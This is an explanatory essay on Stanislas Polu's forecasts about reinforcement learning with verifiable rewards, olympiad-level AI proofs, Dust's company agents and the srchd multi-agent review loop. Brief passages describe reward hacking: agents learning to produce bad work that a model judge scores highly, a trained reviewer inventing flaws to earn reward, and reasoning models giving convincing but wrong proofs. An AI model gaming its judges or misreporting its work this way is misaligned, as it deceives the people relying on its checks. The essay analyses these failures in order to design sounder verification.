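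Lucky guesses could inflate the scores at large k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would hit a given answer about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for a small set of very hard problems and usually found at least one valid solution, so guessing doesn't explain all the correct answers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as successful only if its answer and reasoning were both correct, with another language model judging the reasoning. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on the AIME at every k they tried.

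Another reply was that the training runs had been too short and too narrow. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science questions and logic puzzles. It learned to solve some kinds of puzzle that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest on tasks where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tasks where it was already strong, the range of problems solved shrank, as Yue and colleagues had found.

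Polu's experiments support the more hopeful side of this dispute. His eight rounds of expert iteration raised the score at 64 attempts as well as at one, and only the trained prover solved any of the inequalities at depth six. But 64 attempts is a fairly small number, and the starting model might have overtaken the trained one with more. Lean also rules out lucky guesses, since it rejects invalid proofs.

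The disagreement is partly about how many attempts are worth counting. A model that finds a solution once in 100,000 tries can solve the problem only in theory. If training raises that rate to one in ten, the model can use the solution as a step towards something harder, and then learn from that too. But the tests by Yue and colleagues show that training doesn't always extend a model's range this way, because concentrating on the solutions it finds easiest can make it lose others.

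### The forecast and what followed

By the time High Agency released its interview, some people already saw o1 as the breakthrough Polu had been waiting for. In *I spent two days testing DeepSeek R1*, Lee (2025) recalled calling the o1 preview "easily the biggest jump in reasoning capabilities since the original GPT-4".

Polu had better grounds for doubting the older route to progress, training larger models on more text. In *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Raschka took the muted response to GPT-4.5 and Llama 4, both non-reasoning models, as a sign that scaling size and data alone was approaching its limits. OpenAI's o3 was a clear improvement on its predecessor, o1, and OpenAI staff said it had used ten times as much training compute. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, similarly argued in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already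 Been Made* that pre-training would bring diminishing returns and that reasoning would define 2025.

The new gains came largely from verifiable rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes a "massive step" in performance from the end of 2024, driven by models that train on such rewards and then use more computation for each answer. Polu was right to expect that a verifier would make progress possible, but the verifiers that DeepSeek described were answer keys and software tests, which are much cruder than Lean.

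In July 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in ordinary language, written within the contest's time limit. A year earlier, DeepMind had needed problems translated by hand, proofs in Lean and several days to reach the silver-medal standard. Latent Space's *Captaining IMO Gold, Deep Think, On-Policy RL, Feeling the AGI in Singapore*, which features Yi Tay, who worked on Deep Think, describes a wider turn at DeepMind towards reasoning driven by reinforcement learning.

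These results are hard to reconcile with a plateau since GPT-4, and Polu has changed his view. In June 2026 he told MLOps Community that models seemed to be improving consistently, and described an "awaking" at the end of 2025, after which heavier use made Dust's flat prices unsustainable. He said models were "clearly superhuman" on some tasks but could fail badly at slightly different ones. Summify's *The Model-Agnostic AI Platform Betting That No Single Lab Will Win*, a machine-written summary of another interview, reports that he admitted being wrong about when a plateau would come. He still expects one eventually, because energy is limited, but told MLOps Community that it could be one year away or a hundred. He no longer thinks a plateau would quickly make models cheap, because demand is now so high that companies that have already bought computing capacity could keep charging a large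 margin.

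## Tasks without a proof checker: company agents and srchd, 2024–2026

Dust's agents mostly do work that has no answer key. In 2024, Polu told Latent Space about one that reads a week of messages in a Slack channel and writes a table of incidents for the company's weekly meeting. A program can confirm that the agent called Slack correctly and produced a table, but it can't easily confirm that the table includes the most important incident.

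A host asked about agents that act on live systems such as Salesforce, where companies keep their sales records and every call has real effects. Polu replied that in that setting "you cannot simulate, so you cannot improve the models". His 2022 prover could fail at a theorem hundreds of times and lose only computing time, whereas an agent can't take back a wrong email to a customer. He said that even improving an agent's written instructions was complicated. Records of past conversations didn't solve the problem, because "you don't know why the person left" and people find it extremely hard to tell from a transcript whether an interaction was productive.

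Training an agent inside the real workflow avoids the need for a simulation, but Feng (2026) pointed out in the conference talk *Learning on the job* that it creates a harder problem, because nobody can replay the interactions. R1's training compared several answers to the same question and rewarded the better ones, but after a customer has replied to one email, nobody can find out what a different email would have achieved.

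### Users and models as judges

Polu proposed two substitutes for a verifier. The first was user feedback, which he called "a product issue." Dust had to get people to give feedback so that an agent's builder could revise the agent. If Dust later began to train models, it might use the same feedback to adapt them to each company. The second was to have language models evaluate the conversations.

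User feedback favours work that looks right. Someone who receives a neat table with one wrong figure may approve it, since checking every figure would mean doing the job again. If they do spot the mistake, they may just stop using the tool. Gabriel Hubert, Polu's co-founder, told Sequoia Capital that people who do well with these tools expect drafts that save them time rather than answers that are always correct. The user then acts as the verifier, which works when checking a draft is much quicker than writing one and the user knows enough to check it.

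A model can score every conversation, but it works from the same transcript that people find hard to judge, and the transcript doesn't show what happened after the user left. If a company trains agents on the model's scores, the agents can learn to produce bad work that the model scores highly. DeepSeek gave a similar reason for not using a neural network to reward individual steps of R1's reasoning.

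Dust did little formal evaluation at the time. Polu said the company had more important work to do, since choosing the better of two GPT-4 models might bring a 5% improvement, while work on the product could bring far more. He expected to need proper evaluations eventually, "because we still want to be serious people".

### From proofs to programs

Polu's older research suggested another route, turning more work into something a program can check. Hubert recalled why Polu had said that mathematics would open the door to software, and software to the rest. People had proved only a few critical systems correct by hand, at great cost. If machines could write the proofs, many more programs could have them.

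The first step is sound because a claim about a program can be a theorem. For example, someone can write "for every input, this function never reads outside its own memory" in a formal language and prove it. A proof covers all the inputs named in the statement, including those that no one has tested.

A proof's value depends on what its theorem covers. Verifying seL4, an operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years, and the proof covers the kernel's whole specified behaviour. A much narrower theorem might state only that a single-threaded program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

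That theorem does not cover larger inputs or programs with several threads. A specification can also be wrong. Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts a list, but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof checker will accept a proof that it does. The programmer also has to require that the output contains the same items as the input. The same weakness let Polu's 2022 model prove an exercise with a typo in it. A person, or some other check, still has to compare the formal statement with what people want.

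The second step, from software to everything else, is harder because nobody has a specification for a good reply to an angry customer. But some company work could move into software that is easier to test. In June 2026 Polu told MLOps Community that he was excited about small business apps that agents build for a single company. Each app would run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that holds both the program and its data. Dust could save a snapshot of the sandbox and "go back in time easily".

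Polu presented this as a convenient way to package software, but it would also remove part of the obstacle he had described in 2024. If agents can restore the same starting state, they can attempt a task ten times and someone can compare the results. The sandbox can't undo effects outside it, such as an email that a customer has already read.

### srchd and the outer loop

Polu also built srchd, an open-source system that uses already trained models to work on hard problems. It is an outer loop, meaning a system that runs, compares and combines many attempts by the models without changing their weights. Polu gave a talk titled "The Outer-Loop Era" at the DotAI conference in November 2025.

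The arrangement resembles academic publishing. Several agents work on the same problem. When one has a result, it publishes it to the others, who review it and can cite it in their own work. A partial result can save the other agents from finding it again, much as a proved lemma helps with a longer proof. An agent can also propose a publication as a solution to the whole problem.

The agents can also edit their own prompts, the instructions that a model reads before it starts work. An agent that has wasted hours on a bad approach could add a warning to its prompt to avoid repeating the mistake. This is self-improvement in a limited sense, because srchd stores the improvement only in the edited prompts and the publications, and the model's parameters stay the same. Expert iteration changed the parameters, so the model could do better on other problems without any reminder.

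An outer loop has practical advantages for a company like Dust, which doesn't train models. The loop can run on any model available through a provider and switch to a better one as soon as it comes out. It also doesn't need correct answers to train on, though it still needs a way to judge which of its many results are credible.

Polu has applied srchd to olympiad problems, ARC-AGI-2 and the search for software flaws. Some of these results are easier to check than others. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The agents can test a proposed rule on the example pairs, and a program can compare the final grid with the right answer. A human reviewer should confirm that a suspected software flaw is real and judge how serious it is. An olympiad proof in ordinary language needs an expert marker. Approval by other agents can help decide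 what to work on next, but it isn't an independent check in any of the three.

### When reviewers agree

Agreement among reviewers is worth most when they make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer accepts a flawed proof one time in five. If three reviewers err independently, the chance that all of them accept it is

0.2³ = 0.008

or less than one in 100. If all three are copies of one model and miss the flaw for the same reason, the chance could stay close to one in five.

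This becomes more serious when agents search through many attempts. Suppose they produce 1,000 proofs, only one is correct, and the three independent reviewers always accept a correct proof. The reviewers will also accept about eight flawed ones, so an accepted proof has only about one chance in nine of being right. On a harder problem, where one attempt in 10,000 is correct, the chance falls to about one in 80. Lean rejects practically every invalid proof, so Polu's prover could make as many attempts as its compute allowed without this problem.

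Vaid's experiments suggest that a shared record of publications could spread false shortcuts as well as useful lemmas, and that negative reviews may not stop the shortcuts. The experiments didn't test srchd, where agents are supposed to criticize what they read. A safer design would show some reviewers only the problem and the proposed solution, without the discussion.

### Proofs in ordinary language

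The best evidence that models can improve without a proof checker comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the contest Polu's team had worked towards. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard there, writing its proofs in ordinary language. Three of its developers, Alex Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown, discussed it in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. Wei said that much of the earlier work in reinforcement learning had relied on verifiable rewards, and that the first encouraging sign was progress on "hard-to-verify tasks". The team also had the model think for much longer and ran many attempts in parallel, with several agents, but it didn't explain the method in detail.

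OpenAI chose not to use Lean because it wanted techniques that would work outside mathematics. Wei argued that informal reasoning applies to much more of the world than anyone can formalize. Brown thought a general model and a formal system could work better together, and told the interviewer it would be wrong to conclude that informal checking had matched or overtaken formal checking.

To grade the final proofs, OpenAI hired former olympiad medallists. Three of them read each proof, and they agreed every time on whether it was correct, which makes "hard to verify" a debatable description. Most people would have struggled to check the proofs, and Brown, who had studied mathematics at university, couldn't follow them. But the proofs had a definite standard of correctness that experts could apply consistently. Polu's company transcripts are hard to verify in a deeper sense, because even careful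 readers may not be able to say whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI's result is therefore strong evidence that training can work when checking takes a lot of expert work, but weaker evidence that it can work when the standard of success is unclear.

The model's failure on the sixth problem was also encouraging, because after a great deal of computation it gave no answer instead of inventing a proof. Brown said mathematicians had often complained that earlier reasoning models produced convincing but wrong arguments, which they had to search for errors as small as a reversed inequality. A model that gives no answer when it fails sends reviewers fewer flawed proofs, which matters a lot when correct ones are rare.

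*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a method for training the reviewer itself. DeepSeek used scores from human experts to train a language model to find problems in a written proof and give it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The reviewer could earn a reward by giving the right score while inventing problems, so DeepSeek added a check on whether the problems were real. It then used the reviewer's scores to train a model that writes proofs. That model also had to assess its own work, and received a higher reward for reporting a mistake than for claiming that a bad proof was correct.

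DeepSeek's model reached the gold-medal standard on the 2025 olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam contest with plenty of computation. So a trained reviewer can take over much of Lean's role in training, at least in mathematics. But the reviewer's own training began with human judgements, and it can still be wrong.

### What people still have to check

A company can't assume that an agent that does well at one job will do well at a similar one. In his June 2026 interview with MLOps Community, Polu called models "super jagged" and said this unevenness is why people share what an agent produces but rarely the messy session behind it. Even for a routine job such as filling in Salesforce, he would use the best model available, because it might add "one nine of reliability". An agent that makes 200 entries a week gets about two wrong if it is 99% reliable, and one every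 five weeks if it is 99.9% reliable. With enough reliability, Polu said, people can go from checking every result to checking once a week, and finally stop checking.

To be 95% confident that the agent makes fewer than one mistake in 1,000 entries, a company would have to check about 3,000 entries and find no mistakes. That is feasible for sales records but not for a project that happens once. Brown made the related point that if a model needs a month of reasoning to finish a task, testing it on that task also takes a month.

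For longer projects, Polu expects people to stay involved throughout. In June he estimated that the longest tasks agents could handle took about half a day, mostly in coding. He said a week's work usually needs several people even without AI, so he was "quite convinced" that many humans would have to steer the agents doing it. Dust already prepares its weekly meeting this way. An agent drafts the slides from company data, asks the person responsible for each one what to add or highlight, reminds anyone who is late, and combines the results. Administrators can also require a user's approval before an agent takes a risky action, such as sending an email.
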